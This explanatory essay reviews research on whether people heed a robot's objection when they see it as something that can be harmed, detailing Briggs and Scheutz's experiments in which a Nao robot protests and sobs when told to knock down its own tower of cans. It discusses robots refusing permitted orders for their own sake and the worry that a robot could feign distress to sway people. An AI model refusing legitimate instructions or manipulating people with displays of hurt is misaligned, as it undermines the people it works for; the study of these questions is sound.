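# Robots as moral patients: does seeing a robot as something that can be harmed make people heed its objection?

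## What it means to see a robot as a moral patient and to heed its objection

Some robots can object to an order instead of carrying it out. Researchers in human-robot interaction have found that some people then withdraw the order, while others repeat it until the robot gives in. One explanation is that people take the objection seriously when they see the robot as a moral patient, meaning something that others can harm or wrong.

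In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) gave participants a short vignette in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot's possible responses included lifting the crate anyway, refusing and offering to fetch a dolly, and refusing by saying that it is worried because the lift "could harm me or others". The supervisor must then drop the order or repeat it. A supervisor who drops it may be thinking of a colleague standing nearby or of the repair bill, or may find it awkward to argue. The supervisor may also be responding to the word "me" and not want to hurt the robot.

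The participants' ratings cannot distinguish between these motives, because no rating measured whether participants thought damage would be bad for the robot. Participants judged refusals that offered an alternative the safest and most trustworthy, and refusals that voiced worry the most empathic.

### Moral patients and moral agents

A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong or harm, so its treatment matters morally for its own sake. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. Most adults are both. An infant is only a patient, because hurting one is a grave wrong but nobody blames a five-month-old for pulling hair. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) points out that corporations are roughly the opposite, since people hold them responsible for a great deal but grant them few rights.

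"Patient" here has its old meaning of one who undergoes something. Robot researchers also use the word more broadly, for anything an action affects. A washing machine is the patient of a kick in that broader sense, which leaves open whether the kick wrongs the machine.

People can see a robot as a moral patient whether or not it is one. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, studies this perception and sets aside the separate questions of whether a robot has the properties that would make it a patient, such as a capacity for pain, and whether people owe it moral consideration. On Banks's working definition, a person perceives a robot as a moral patient if their mental model of it (their ideas about what it is and how it works) includes some belief that it can benefit or suffer at the hands of others. That belief can be mistaken. The roboticist Briggs (2015), in *Overselling*,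 expected naive users to err mostly by ascribing more patiency to a robot than its inner workings warrant.

### Experience and agency

Psychologists study these perceptions as mind perception, which *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) defines as seeing mental capacities in something, such as thought, desire, feeling or suffering. The standard account, from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), divides these capacities into two groups. The researchers collected 2,399 online surveys about thirteen characters, including an infant, a dog, God, a dead woman and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared pairs of characters on a single capacity or personal judgement. The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters.

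The items fell into two groups. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered eleven items, led by hunger, fear and pain. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, covered seven, including self-control, memory and communication. When respondents said which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). When they said which character it would pain them more to harm, their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Perceived experience is therefore the part of mind perception most closely tied to patiency. Respondents rated Kismet as having moderate agency, between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and about as much experience as the dead woman.

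Only one of those thirteen characters was a robot, and that robot is now old. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 people in the United States rate fourteen AI systems and twelve other entities on scales from 0 to 100. They measured moral patiency by asking how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserves. Among the AI systems, a robot puppy named Jennie scored highest, at 36, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner lowest, at 18. An adult human scored 95, and every AI system scored below an ant. Across the AI systems, perceived experience predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as perceived agency.

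Low scores on that scale need careful interpretation, because a rock scored 12 and few people can have thought that a rock has interests. Jennie, the robot puppy, scored 36, well above its score of 17 for experience. Some respondents may have thought it wrong to break a robot puppy because somebody owns or loves it, which is concern for the owner.

The division into two is open to dispute. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, replicated the 2007 result with the original method but got a different result with a new one. In their first study, each participant judged a single being, a beetle or a robot, on forty capacities, instead of comparing many characters on one capacity. The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers called body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (pride, guilt, feeling disrespected) and mind (seeing, remembering, communicating).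 Pain and pride, which both count as experience in the 2007 scheme, were in different groups. A person might therefore think that a protesting robot can feel slighted, or mind seeing its work undone, without thinking that it feels pain, and a questionnaire only about pain would miss that.

In mind perception research, "agency" means planning and acting. In the experiments on robot protest, "agency" ratings record how autonomous or person-like participants find the robot, not whether they think it can suffer. In *Overselling*, Briggs reports that a robot's appearance made no significant difference to agency ratings, but then draws a conclusion about ascribed "agency/patiency". A robot can score high on agency and low on patiency. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people may credit a robot with complex goals but doubt that it feels pain or fear, while they readily credit a baby with sensations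 and recognise how little it can intend. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) likewise treats autonomy and sentience as separate ideas that people hold about AI. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, respondents attributed about as much moral responsibility to a Tesla self-driving car as to a chimpanzee, though they thought the car could feel very little.

### The patiency hypothesis

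In one sentence of the discussion in *When Robots Object* (2015), Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz stated the hypothesis that an important ingredient in taking a robot's objection seriously is perceiving the robot as an agent, "or more specifically, as moral patient", meaning an entity to which something bad could be done. They credited the idea, and experimental support for it, to two earlier studies from their laboratory in which a robot protested an order to knock down a tower of cans.

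The phrase "more specifically" is odd because, by the definitions above, a moral patient is not a kind of agent, as the example of the infant shows. Perhaps the researchers meant only that people must see the robot as someone. The word "ingredient" is also loose enough to cover claims of very different strength.

People can probably take some of a robot's objections seriously without seeing the robot as a patient. The supervisor who drops the order because the crate might fall on a colleague has taken the objection seriously and need have no view about the robot's welfare. A narrower claim is that perceived patiency is *necessary* for taking seriously the objections a robot makes on its own behalf, but people also have reason to listen to those to avoid a repair bill. Narrowing the claim further to listening *for the robot's sake* makes it nearly true by definition, because nobody can act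 for the sake of something they believe has no welfare.

People can see someone as a moral patient without taking that person's objection seriously. A parent carrying a furious toddler to the bath has no doubt that the toddler can suffer, but may still ignore the protest. Perceived patiency may therefore not be *sufficient* to make people take a robot's objection seriously either.

The remaining claim is that perceived patiency *raises the chance* that a person takes the objection seriously, other things being equal. This is the most plausible of the three, and experiments can test it, but a correlation is not enough to support it because people may change how they see a victim to fit what they have already done. Gray, Young and Waytz describe an experiment in which participants who had eaten beef jerky on instruction later ascribed less mind to cows than participants who had eaten cashews.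 Someone who has just forced a robot to obey has a similar motive to decide that it could not be hurt. If a researcher measures perceived mind only at the end, low ratings could be a result of insisting, and the researcher would mistake them for its cause.

It is safer to change how people see the robot beforehand and then watch what they do, but this is harder than it sounds. Banks found in earlier work that changing a robot's behaviour did not reliably produce a given reaction, and that how people interpreted the behaviour mattered more than its form. An experimenter who gives a robot a sad voice therefore still has to check that participants heard sadness. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* also cites research in which most indirect signs of seeing a mind in a robot, such as how people predict its behaviour, did not match what they said outright. A useful exception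 here is that indirect signs of seeing *feelings* in the robot did match people's explicit answers.

### Heeding and complying

Heeding an objection means treating it as a reason to reconsider, while complying with it means doing as the robot asks. The supervisor would comply by leaving the crate where it is. Briggs and colleagues are referring to heeding when they describe people as open to objections "even if they might end up being dismissed".

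People can heed a robot's objection without complying with it, and the reverse also happens. A supervisor can listen to the warning, inspect the load, conclude that the rated limit has a generous margin and repeat the order. That supervisor heeded the robot and overruled it. Another may take the refusal for a software fault and go to find a forklift, so the crate stays on the floor even though nobody has considered the objection.

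An experimenter can easily count how many people insisted despite the robot's objection. The experimenter has to infer whether the others heeded the robot, based on their hesitation, their questions to the robot, or the reasons they give afterwards. People may also give way out of embarrassment or because they guess the experimenter wants them to.

Many of these experiments use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself. In Briggs and colleagues' version, the experimenter left the room, listened in on the participant's commands and operated the robot remotely, following a fixed script of replies.

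### Refusal by design and the worry about manipulation

Engineers have practical reasons to want robots that refuse some orders. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go on a green light while a driver is running the red. Someone asks an assistant bot to write and send phishing emails. A passenger orders a robot taxi to drive off the road, which would be safe for the passenger but would wreck the taxi. They argue that the machine should refuse in each case and justify its refusal.

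They also want people to make the final decision in many cases. A user could override a refusal on legal or ethical grounds after accepting liability for the result, but could not override one that protects bystanders. They ask the user to consider the robot's reason and then decide, which is very close to heeding. None of this requires anyone to see the robot as a moral patient. When they discuss a robot that refuses in order to protect itself, they are concerned about who owns it and about its inability to protect people once damaged.

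If the patiency hypothesis holds in any strong form, it is a problem for this programme, because the guide dog's owner might ignore a good warning on the grounds that it comes from a mere device, and designers would be tempted to make the device seem hurt. A show of hurt would work equally well for a robot that had a bad reason for objecting, or none. The researcher Wieringa told Popular Science, in *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, that people feel more guilt about mistreating a robot that can feign distress. Briggs thought that overselling a robot's behaviour could do more damage than overselling its looks. A humanlike body that disappoints does its owner little harm, whereas a robot that acts as if it cares can draw a person into years of attachment to something unable to return it.

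## Why perceived patiency might matter, and the rival explanations

If people heed a robot's objection because they think the robot can suffer, something must link that belief to their behavior. Moral psychology offers one link, but the behavior can also be explained without that link.

### From perceived suffering to a withdrawn order

The connection comes from the theory of dyadic morality, which Gray and colleagues set out in 2012. They argue that people understand every moral wrong through one mental template, a "dyad" of an agent who intentionally causes harm and a patient who suffers it. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) illustrates the template with a sentence about a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. "Gish" is not a word, but readers still judge that the man did something immoral, because they can see that he acted on purpose and hurt someone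 vulnerable.

The case for the patiency hypothesis applies this template to an order. The person giving the order is the agent, and the robot's protest suggests that the order will hurt it. If the person believes that the robot can suffer, they see themselves as an agent about to hurt a patient, so the order looks wrong. Most people dislike doing wrong, so they stop to reconsider. A person who believes that the robot cannot suffer sees no patient, so the order does not look wrong to them.

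*Robots As Intentional Agents*, a review of research on seeing minds in robots, supports part of this argument. It reports that people feel less guilty about harming agents they regard as mindless. But people can feel guilty and insist anyway, since concern for the robot would be one consideration among several. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, the fuller report of the experiments with the tower of cans, Briggs and Scheutz (2014) doubted that many participants would have spared the tower if they had stood to earn a sizeable sum for knocking it down.

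Dyadic morality also allows moral judgement to influence perceived suffering. Gray and colleagues hold that people who see a wrongdoer tend to infer a victim, which they call dyadic completion. In one experiment they describe, participants read about someone burning a flag and then rated how much a cut finger or a stubbed toe would hurt. The more immoral they thought the flag burning, the more painful they rated the injuries. Their moral judgements were not linked to how disgusting they found a tin of sardines. Participants who think it unfair to make a robot destroy its own work might likewise come to see the robot as suffering. In that case, they would back down because the order seemed unfair, and the perceived suffering would be a by-product.

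The theory has become looser since 2012. Schein and Gray concede that the early claims outpaced the evidence. In their revision, people condemn an act according to whether it breaks a norm, how bad it makes them feel and how much harm they perceive. Schein and Gray also count anything that people see as vulnerable as a patient, including the environment and future generations. Other psychologists reject the central idea. A critical essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology cast doubt on the promise to reduce all moral concepts to harm.

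In the 2012 version, a person can judge that an order wrongs a robot only if they see the robot as able to suffer. The later version still requires perceived harm, along with a broken norm and a bad feeling, but the robot may only have to look vulnerable to some kind of damage. Some philosophers separate patiency from feeling altogether, and *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) names Tollon as one of them. It also cites Moosavi, who asks whether a machine has a good of its own, meaning roughly that things can go well or badly for it, and argues that machine learning brings AI no closer to having one. An ordinary participant might likewise see a robot as a patient while rating its capacity for pain at zero.

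### Moral typecasting

A robot might refuse on principle, explaining that it would be wrong to destroy someone else's work, or it might kneel and sob. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) suggests that these two protests would have opposite effects on how people see the robot. In a typical wrong, the agent and the patient are different people. Gray and Wegner argue that observers therefore cast each person in one role and keep seeing them that way. Moral agents, whether good or bad, come to seem less sensitive to pain, and victims come to seem less responsible for what they do.

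One of their experiments closely resembles a principled refusal. Fifty participants read about two employees of a company whose new chief executive planned to scrap its green policies. Jeffrey walked out of a meeting in protest, and Michael followed. Later, both men had scalding coffee spilled on them. Participants rated which man felt more pain, from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey). The average was 3.16, closer to Michael. In another experiment, participants divided imaginary tablets that cause brief pain between pairs of people. They gave more to the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa than to a schoolteacher and a radiology technician.

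By the same logic, people may see a robot that refuses on principle as a moral agent and worry less about hurting it. They may see a sobbing robot as easier to hurt but a poorer judge of right and wrong. If a robot did both, each behavior might weaken the other's effect.

The evidence for typecasting is weaker than this prediction suggests. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2018. It covered only the unsurprising finding that people hold an adult who harms a baby more responsible than a baby who harms an adult. Gray and Wegner warn that they mostly asked participants to compare two people directly, because some effects were harder to detect otherwise, and that they measured judgements, not behaviour.

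Research on AI systems gives mixed support for typecasting. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants ascribed less moral patiency to an assistant that had acted immorally than to one that had acted neutrally, as typecasting predicts. The drop was smaller for a chatbot than for a human, perhaps because people already ascribe so little patiency to chatbots. A person who regards a robot's refusal as misbehaviour might likewise ascribe less patiency to the robot.

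Ladak and colleagues found that people ascribed more moral patiency to AI systems that they saw as better at planning and acting, and that this link was stronger for AI systems than for other entities. This does not contradict Gray and Wegner, who found typecasting only for *moral* agency. In their experiments, a man who persuaded a colleague to leave a restaurant without paying seemed less sensitive to pain than the colleague, but a man who persuaded a colleague to book particular flights did not. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes a 2024 experiment with 1,163 participants that is harder to reconcile with typecasting. Helpful behaviour towards others and emotional expression were among the features that most increased people's moral consideration for an AI. If typecasting makes good agents seem harder to hurt, one might expect helpfulness to reduce that consideration.

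### Four senses of believing a robot

People can find a robot's protest believable without believing that the robot is upset. Briggs and Scheutz distinguish four senses of "believable", which they label Bel1 to Bel4.

In Bel1, people behave towards the robot as they would towards a being with a more sophisticated mind, whatever they think of its actual mind; they might apologise to it, for example. In Bel2, they feel what they would feel if a living creature behaved that way, such as a pang at the sound of sobbing. In Bel3, they recognise what the behaviour expresses, such as distress when a robot has its head in its hands. In Bel4, they believe the robot really has that mental state, in this case that it is distressed.

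Briggs and Scheutz regard recognition as necessary for the other senses but not enough to dissuade anyone. They also describe how a person may react viscerally to a robot's apparent distress and still carry on, because they do not believe the robot is actually distressed.

The claim that people heed a robot *only* if they see it as a moral patient depends on Bel4. Some people will feel a pang at the robot's sobs even though they regard them as a sound file. If they back down, it is because of the pang, not because they believe the robot can suffer.

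In practice it is hard to tell feeling sorry for a robot from believing that it can be harmed. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* notes that people often treat robots as if they had experiences, and even feel bad for them, regardless of what they explicitly believe. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* explains how a person could both see a robot as something that can be harmed and believe that it can't. People who think of the robot in terms of everyday interaction can see it as open to harm, especially if it shows distress, while those who think about its inner workings can conclude that it feels no pain and is not a moral patient. Participants answering a questionnaire after an experiment may well think about the robot's inner workings, even if they thought about it quite differently while it was sobbing.

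Briggs and Scheutz tried to test feeling and belief separately. They used participants' reported discomfort as the sign of Bel2 and the agency participants ascribed to the robot as the sign of Bel4, and predicted that people who scored higher on either would hesitate more. But the agency questions covered matters such as whether the robot seemed autonomous or remote-controlled, so the answers are a poor guide to whether anyone believed the robot was distressed.

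### The rival explanations

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues studied how people treat computers and other media, and argued that people apply social rules to machines automatically. In a passage that Briggs and colleagues quote, Nass and two co-authors add that people do this "even though they report that such attributions are inappropriate". On this social-response account, a person who hears "please, no" hesitates out of habit, much as people thank a voice assistant. This explanation requires only Bel1.

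The social-response account can explain why people would heed a machine's objection even if they think it feels almost nothing. This is an advantage because no AI system in the survey by Ladak and colleagues scored above 17 out of 100 for experience, so few participants in a typical experiment may hold the belief that the strong patiency hypothesis requires. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* describes social patiency as the capacity to have one's "face" (roughly, one's standing in front of others) threatened or affirmed. Repeating an order over someone's objection is rude, and people may avoid being rude to a robot without any view on whether it feels pain.

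The account is weak because it leaves open what triggers the habit. Briggs and colleagues point out that it could be the robot's voice or another feature of the robot or the conversation. Unless the trigger is specified, the account can fit almost any result after the fact. It also makes it hard to tell whether people are heeding the objection. Briggs and colleagues argue that anyone who follows the normal rules for handling a complaint must be open to the complaint, but people can also follow those rules without thinking about it.

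Briggs and colleagues themselves propose the justification account, hypothesising that people attend mainly to the content of an objection and the reason behind it, and much less to how the robot communicates it. This makes sense because a reason can be good whoever gives it. If a robot warns that a crate exceeds its rated load, the supervisor can check the label. People leave a building when the smoke alarm goes off without believing that the alarm has a mind.

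The account is harder to separate from the patiency hypothesis when the reason the robot gives concerns the robot itself. In the tower experiments, the robot objected that it had just built the tower and had worked hard on it. Hard work is a reason to spare the tower only if the work matters to someone, most obviously the robot. Participants who accepted that reason may have been treating the robot as a patient.

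A cleaner experiment would include a robot that refuses without giving a reason, a condition that Briggs and colleagues acknowledge they lacked. Briggs and Scheutz also ask how people would react to an unjustified protest, such as one from a robot that has misunderstood the situation. Once people notice the mistake, they should overrule the robot if they were responding to its reasons, but still hesitate if they were responding to its apparent suffering, because a mistaken robot can seem just as upset.

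According to the role account, how people react to a robot's refusal depends on what they think the robot is for. Briggs and Scheutz raised it to explain why participants who forced the robot to obey found it more annoying and less cooperative than the others did. Those participants may have assumed that the robot was obliged to knock down every tower, in which case each protest was a failure to do its job. Whether or not either machine has feelings, an owner might accept a refusal from a robot guide dog, which is there to stop people walking into traffic, but not from a dishwasher.

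Participants also have a role. In the tower experiments, they read in the briefing sheet that the more cans the robot knocked over, the better. A conscientious participant might therefore insist despite feeling sorry for the robot. An experimenter could test the role account by changing the same robot's job description, for example by telling half the participants that it is supposed to question orders.

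Finally, people may give up because the robot seems unable to comply. Briggs and Scheutz note that a robot that shuts down or refuses obstructs the operator but may not change their mind. Someone who has given the same command twice without result may suspect a faulty microphone and move on to another tower. The results would look the same as if the robot had persuaded them. One way to tell the two apart would be to let participants knock the tower down themselves with a stick, since those who had only given up on the robot would do so.

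### Objecting on someone else's behalf

A robot can also object because an order would hurt somebody else. A supervisor who drops an order because a crate might fall on a colleague needs no view about the robot's welfare, so such cases count against the claim that people heed a robot only if they see it as a moral patient. They fit dyadic morality, because the colleague is the patient and the robot only passes on a warning. But the theory then supports only the weaker claim that people must see *some* patient to heed an objection.

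A defender of the patiency hypothesis might reply that people listen only to those they regard as fellow moral beings. This is more plausible for moral judgements than for warnings, since people may want to know whether a robot understands right and wrong before they believe it when it says an order is unethical. But that understanding is a mark of a moral agent, so the reply supports a claim about agents instead of patients.

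Typecasting even suggests that speaking up for a victim could make a robot look more like an agent. Gray and Wegner found that participants held a schoolteacher more responsible for a revolt against terrorists on a train when he was travelling with a frightened orphan than with a decorated Red Cross pilot.

In one version of Briggs and Scheutz's tower experiment, one robot built the tower while another watched, and the participant then ordered the watching robot to knock it down. The watching robot protested that the other robot had worked hard on the tower. Briggs and Scheutz reasoned that participants who wanted to spare the builder would hesitate more when the builder received the order, while those who wanted to avoid upsetting whichever robot was showing distress would hesitate equally in both versions.

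This design cannot rule out perceived patiency, because the watching robot also sobbed and could itself have been seen as a patient. The victim was also a robot, so participants who saw no robot as a patient had nobody to protect. A calm robot that objected on behalf of a human would be a better test. Briggs and Scheutz proposed a step in that direction, a robot that objects on the principle that destroying another agent's property is unethical.

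### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes only one feature of the robot or its protest.

| Explanation | More humanlike body | Speech instead of text | No reason, or a bad one | Human victim instead of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patiency hypothesis | More heeding, if the robot seems more able to suffer | More heeding, if the robot seems more able to suffer | Little change, if the robot still seems to suffer | No heeding on the "only if" version; no clear prediction on weaker versions |
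| Social-response account | Probably more people give way | Probably more people give way | Little change, if the robot still objects in a conversational way | Little change |
| Justification account | No change | Little or no change | Much less heeding | More heeding, because the reason is stronger |
| Role account | Change only if the body suggests a different job | No change | Depends on whether the job allows unexplained refusals | More heeding, if the job includes protecting people |
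| Apparent inability | Fewer people give up, if the body looks more capable | Little change, if the message is equally clear | More people give up, because a bare refusal looks like a fault | No change |

Changing the robot's body or voice is a weak test of the patiency hypothesis. Finding that people treat a humanoid and a robot vacuum cleaner alike counts against the hypothesis only if they also saw the humanoid as more able to suffer. Changing the reason for the objection or the victim distinguishes the explanations better, but the role account can still fit many results unless the experimenter also asks participants what they think the robot's job is.

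### Testing for cause and effect

A direct test would change perceived patiency itself. An experimenter could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that the robot experiences damage as something like pain, and tell the rest that it records damage in a log. Everyone would then meet the same robot, doing the same job and making the same objection. Before the robot objected, the experimenter would measure how far participants saw it as a patient, and afterward would record who repeated the order.

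The timing matters because how people have just treated a robot can raise or lower their ratings of its mind. Helping a robot leads people to perceive a mind in it, as the title of *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* states, and there is evidence that harming a robot can have the same effect. Participants who have just spared a robot's tower have arguably helped the robot, and might rate its mind more highly for that reason alone.

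Asking beforehand also has a drawback, since questions about a robot's pain may give participants the idea that it feels pain. The experimenter can check for this by skipping the questions for some participants and comparing their behaviour with that of the others.

If more people back down after hearing about pain, the experimenter still has to show that the description worked by changing how they saw the robot. This is called mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. In an invented example, 100 people hear each description. In the log group, 20 people see the robot as a patient and 40 back down. In the pain group, 60 see it as a patient and 60 back down, so the pain description raised the rate of backing down by 20 percentage points.

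The next step is to compare people who heard the *same* description but saw the robot differently. Suppose that, in both groups, 80% of those who saw a patient backed down, and 30% of those who did not. In the log group, 16 of the 20 who saw a patient and 24 of the 80 who did not backed down, for a total of 40. In the pain group, 48 of 60 and 12 of 40 did, for a total of 60. The pain description raised the share of people who saw a patient by 40 percentage points, and seeing a patient went with a 50-point higher chance of backing down. Multiplying these differences (0.40 × 0.50) gives 0.20, which equals the full 20-point difference in backing down between the groups.

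The same totals could arise without mediation. Suppose instead that 40% of the log group backed down whether or not they saw the robot as a patient (8 of the 20 who did and 32 of the 80 who didn't), as did 60% of the pain group (36 of the 60 who did and 24 of the 40 who didn't). The description would still have changed both perceptions and behaviour, but the perceptions would have made no difference to the behaviour. Perhaps the talk of pain led participants to guess that the experimenter was hoping for kindness.

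Even the pattern that fits mediation leaves some doubt, because the experimenter randomly assigned the descriptions but not how participants perceived the robot. Soft-hearted people may be quicker both to see suffering and to give way to anyone who objects. Measuring soft-heartedness in advance would help, as would changing perceived patiency in several unrelated ways and checking whether behaviour changes each time.

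The same pattern would also be a problem for the strong version of the hypothesis. In the log group, 24 of the 80 people who did not see the robot as a patient backed down. If some of them did so because they had considered its objection, then perceived patiency is not necessary for heeding it, even though it makes backing down more likely.

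## The tower experiments: a robot that protests an order

Briggs and colleagues supported the patiency hypothesis partly with evidence from three small experiments at Tufts University, in which Briggs and Scheutz had students order a robot to knock down a tower of cans. About half of the students whose robot protested left the tower standing. The researchers compared these students with the ones who insisted and found less difference between them than expected.

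### The task and the protest

The robot was a Nao, a humanoid 23 inches tall. Participants read that they would give it spoken commands to knock over three towers of aluminium cans, one blue, one yellow and one red. It responded to four commands: find a tower, knock it down, stop, and end the session. Knocking down one tower was enough to complete the task, although the briefing encouraged participants to topple more.

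In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2012), each participant waited in the room while the experimenter went to switch on a microphone headset. The Nao greeted the participant, placed the last can on the red tower, raised its arms and said, "Yay! I did it!" It introduced itself as Noah and said it was very proud of the tower, which had taken a long time. The experimenter came back with the headset and carried the robot to the middle of the room, where it said, "Please be careful around my tower." The experimenter then left again to operate the robot from outside.

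In the version without a protest, the Nao said "Okay" and walked into whichever tower the participant chose. In the protest version, it did the same with the blue and yellow towers but resisted when the participant chose the red one. It answered the first order with "Look, I just built the red tower!" and the second by saying it had worked really hard on it. At the third order it said "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises. At the fourth it gave in and walked slowly to the tower with its head down, then knelt and sobbed again around when the cans fell. Participants did not know that a fourth order would work. They could switch to another tower at any point, and if they returned to the red one after the sobbing, the robot refused at least once more.

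The main measure was whether the red tower was still standing at the end. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire, mostly on scales from 1 to 9, about how comfortable they had felt, how cooperative the robot was, how much it understood, and whether it seemed autonomous. Briggs and Scheutz also recorded how far the protest had gone when each person gave up, but unfortunately they did not publish a breakdown. It would have shown how many people stopped after the first refusal, when they had heard a reason but seen no distress, and how many stopped after the third, when they had been through both.

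### Experiment 1: with and without a protest

Twenty students took part, ten in each version. All ten students whose robot did not protest had it knock down the red tower, compared with six of the ten whose robot protested.

Briggs and Scheutz used Fisher's exact test to check whether this difference could be luck. The test suits small samples because it counts the possible outcomes directly. Suppose the protest had no effect, so the four people who spared the tower would have done so in either version. There are 4,845 ways to choose four people out of twenty, and in 210 of them all four come from the protest group. Dividing 210 by 4,845 gives .0433, the p-value in the 2014 paper. (The 2012 paper has .4334, evidently a misplaced decimal point.) Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

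The test was one-sided, so it counted only outcomes in which the protest group spared the tower more often. A two-sided test also counts the equally lopsided outcome in which all four people who spared the tower come from the other group, as might happen if a protesting robot irritated people into insisting. That outcome covers another 210 combinations, so the p-value doubles to about .087 and the result is no longer significant. Briggs and Scheutz chose the one-sided test because they expected any effect of a protest to be greater hesitation. That choice is defensible, but the result's significance depends on it. It also depends on all four people having spared the tower, since with only three the one-sided p-value would have been .105.

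The robot's attachment to the tower did not stop anyone from having it knocked down until the robot objected to the order itself. The ten people who met no protest had also watched the robot finish the tower, heard that it was proud of it and heard it ask them to be careful. They already had most of the reasons that the protesting robot would later give, yet none of them spared the tower. On average, they rated their comfort with giving the order at 8.5 out of 9, against 5.0 in the protest group. Perhaps they took the robot's "Okay" as a sign that it didn't mind.

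The protest also changed how participants saw the robot. They rated its comprehension at 7.9, compared with 4.1 in the other group, although the hardware and the hidden operator were the same. They also rated it less cooperative (6.1 compared with 8.7).

How participants acted before deciding is at least as revealing as the final count. Eight of the ten who faced the protest sent the robot to a different tower first, and the other two had left the red tower until last, so they had nowhere else to send it. Some tried to negotiate, although their instruction sheet listed only the four commands. One told the robot to knock down the tower "and then rebuild it", and another offered to help with the rebuilding. An offer to rebuild is good evidence that a person heeded the objection, because it responds to the robot's complaint about lost work. It is weaker evidence that the person saw the robot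 as something that can be harmed, since people might bargain just to find out what the robot can understand.

Another participant faced the same protest and tried to get around it by rebuilding a toppled yellow tower directly in front of the red one, hoping that the robot would walk through both.

### Experiment 2: comparing those who insisted with those who relented

Briggs and Scheutz tested 13 more students in only the protest version to find out why people differed. Eight left the red tower standing and five knocked it down.

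The discussion in the 2014 paper instead counts six topplers out of 13, which appears to be a mistake. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, which Briggs and Scheutz wrote for Scientific American in 2017, reports that 12 of the 23 people who met the protest in the first two experiments spared the tower. That total matches four in one experiment and eight in the other. The published ratings also fit only the original count. Those who relented gave the robot an average cooperation rating of 7.88, which is possible with eight whole-number ratings (63 divided by 8) but not with seven.

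According to a footnote in the 2012 paper, one of the eight never tried to knock down the red tower and so never heard the protest. Of the twelve who did hear it, seven relented.

Experiment 2 strengthens the evidence that protest has an effect. Across the first two experiments, 12 of 23 people spared the tower after the robot protested, and none of 10 did when it didn't protest (two-sided p of about .005). Leaving out the person who never heard the protest barely changes the p-value. Pooling is not ideal, because Experiment 2 had no comparison group of its own and its participants may have differed from the earlier ones, but these results would still be unlikely if protests had no effect.

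In Experiment 2, those who insisted also rated the robot as less autonomous than those who relented did, with averages of 3 and 6.13 on a scale from 1 (remotely controlled) to 9 (autonomous). A second question, on whether the robot appeared remote controlled, produced a similar gap (7.6 against 4.4). The two questions are so alike that their results amount to one finding. The groups did not differ significantly on other questions meant to measure ascribed agency, such as whether the robot seemed more like a human or a computer.

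In 2012, Briggs and Scheutz took this as support for the idea that people hesitate more when they ascribe more agency to a robot. A hidden operator was controlling the robot, and some participants suspected this. Briggs and Scheutz suggested that sobbing looks like "meaningless trickery" to someone who thinks a person is working the controls, whereas someone who thinks the robot is acting by itself may take the sobbing as a sign that something is wrong inside it. On this reading, it mattered little how humanlike the robot seemed, as long as nobody appeared to be controlling it.

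### Experiment 3: a protest about another robot's work

In the third experiment, which Briggs and Scheutz added in the 2014 paper, one robot built the red tower and another received the order to knock it down. The protest followed the same script in the third person ("Nao-7 worked really hard on it"), with the same kneeling and sobbing. Seven of the 14 participants left the tower standing.

| Group | Participants | Left the red tower standing | Average autonomy rating (1–9) |
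|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no protest | 10 | 0 | Not published |
| Experiment 1, protest by the builder | 10 | 4 | Not published |
| Experiment 2, protest by the builder | 13 | 8 | 4.9 |
| Experiment 3, protest by another robot | 14 | 7 | 7.2 |

Briggs and Scheutz found no significant difference in behaviour between Experiments 2 and 3. They inferred that the protest and the display of distress influence people more than which robot is wronged. They may be right, and adding the protest group from Experiment 1 brings the two rates to 52% and 50%. But the samples are too small to show that the rates are equal. For Experiments 2 and 3 alone, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 43 percentage points more sparing when the builder protests to 23 points less.

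Participants rated the robot that spoke up for another robot as considerably more autonomous, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that a robot that considers another's feelings may seem more socially sophisticated, or that participants may have found it hard to believe that one hidden person was operating several robots. The second explanation has nothing to do with the robot's mind, and the comprehension ratings give it some support. They were lower for the robot in Experiment 3 (5.9) than for the one in Experiment 2 (8.3). If people had seen a more sophisticated mind, they would presumably have thought that it understood more.

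Within Experiment 3, those who insisted and those who relented did not differ in how autonomous they thought the robot was, but those who insisted had a stronger sense that it was following their gaze. Briggs and Scheutz wondered whether this reflected guilt, and three participants expressed regret. One would spare the tower next time "because of all the hard work put into it", which repeats the robot's own argument, and another because knocking it down "made the robot cry". But the two who felt most strongly that the robot was watching them expressed no regret, and were instead inclined to change the order of the towers. One of them attributed a mood to the robot but suggested starting with the red tower to "see her mood while knocking down the others".

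### Why discomfort and ascribed agency explained so little

By 2014, Briggs and Scheutz had concluded that neither discomfort nor ascribed agency had strong support as a predictor of who would relent.

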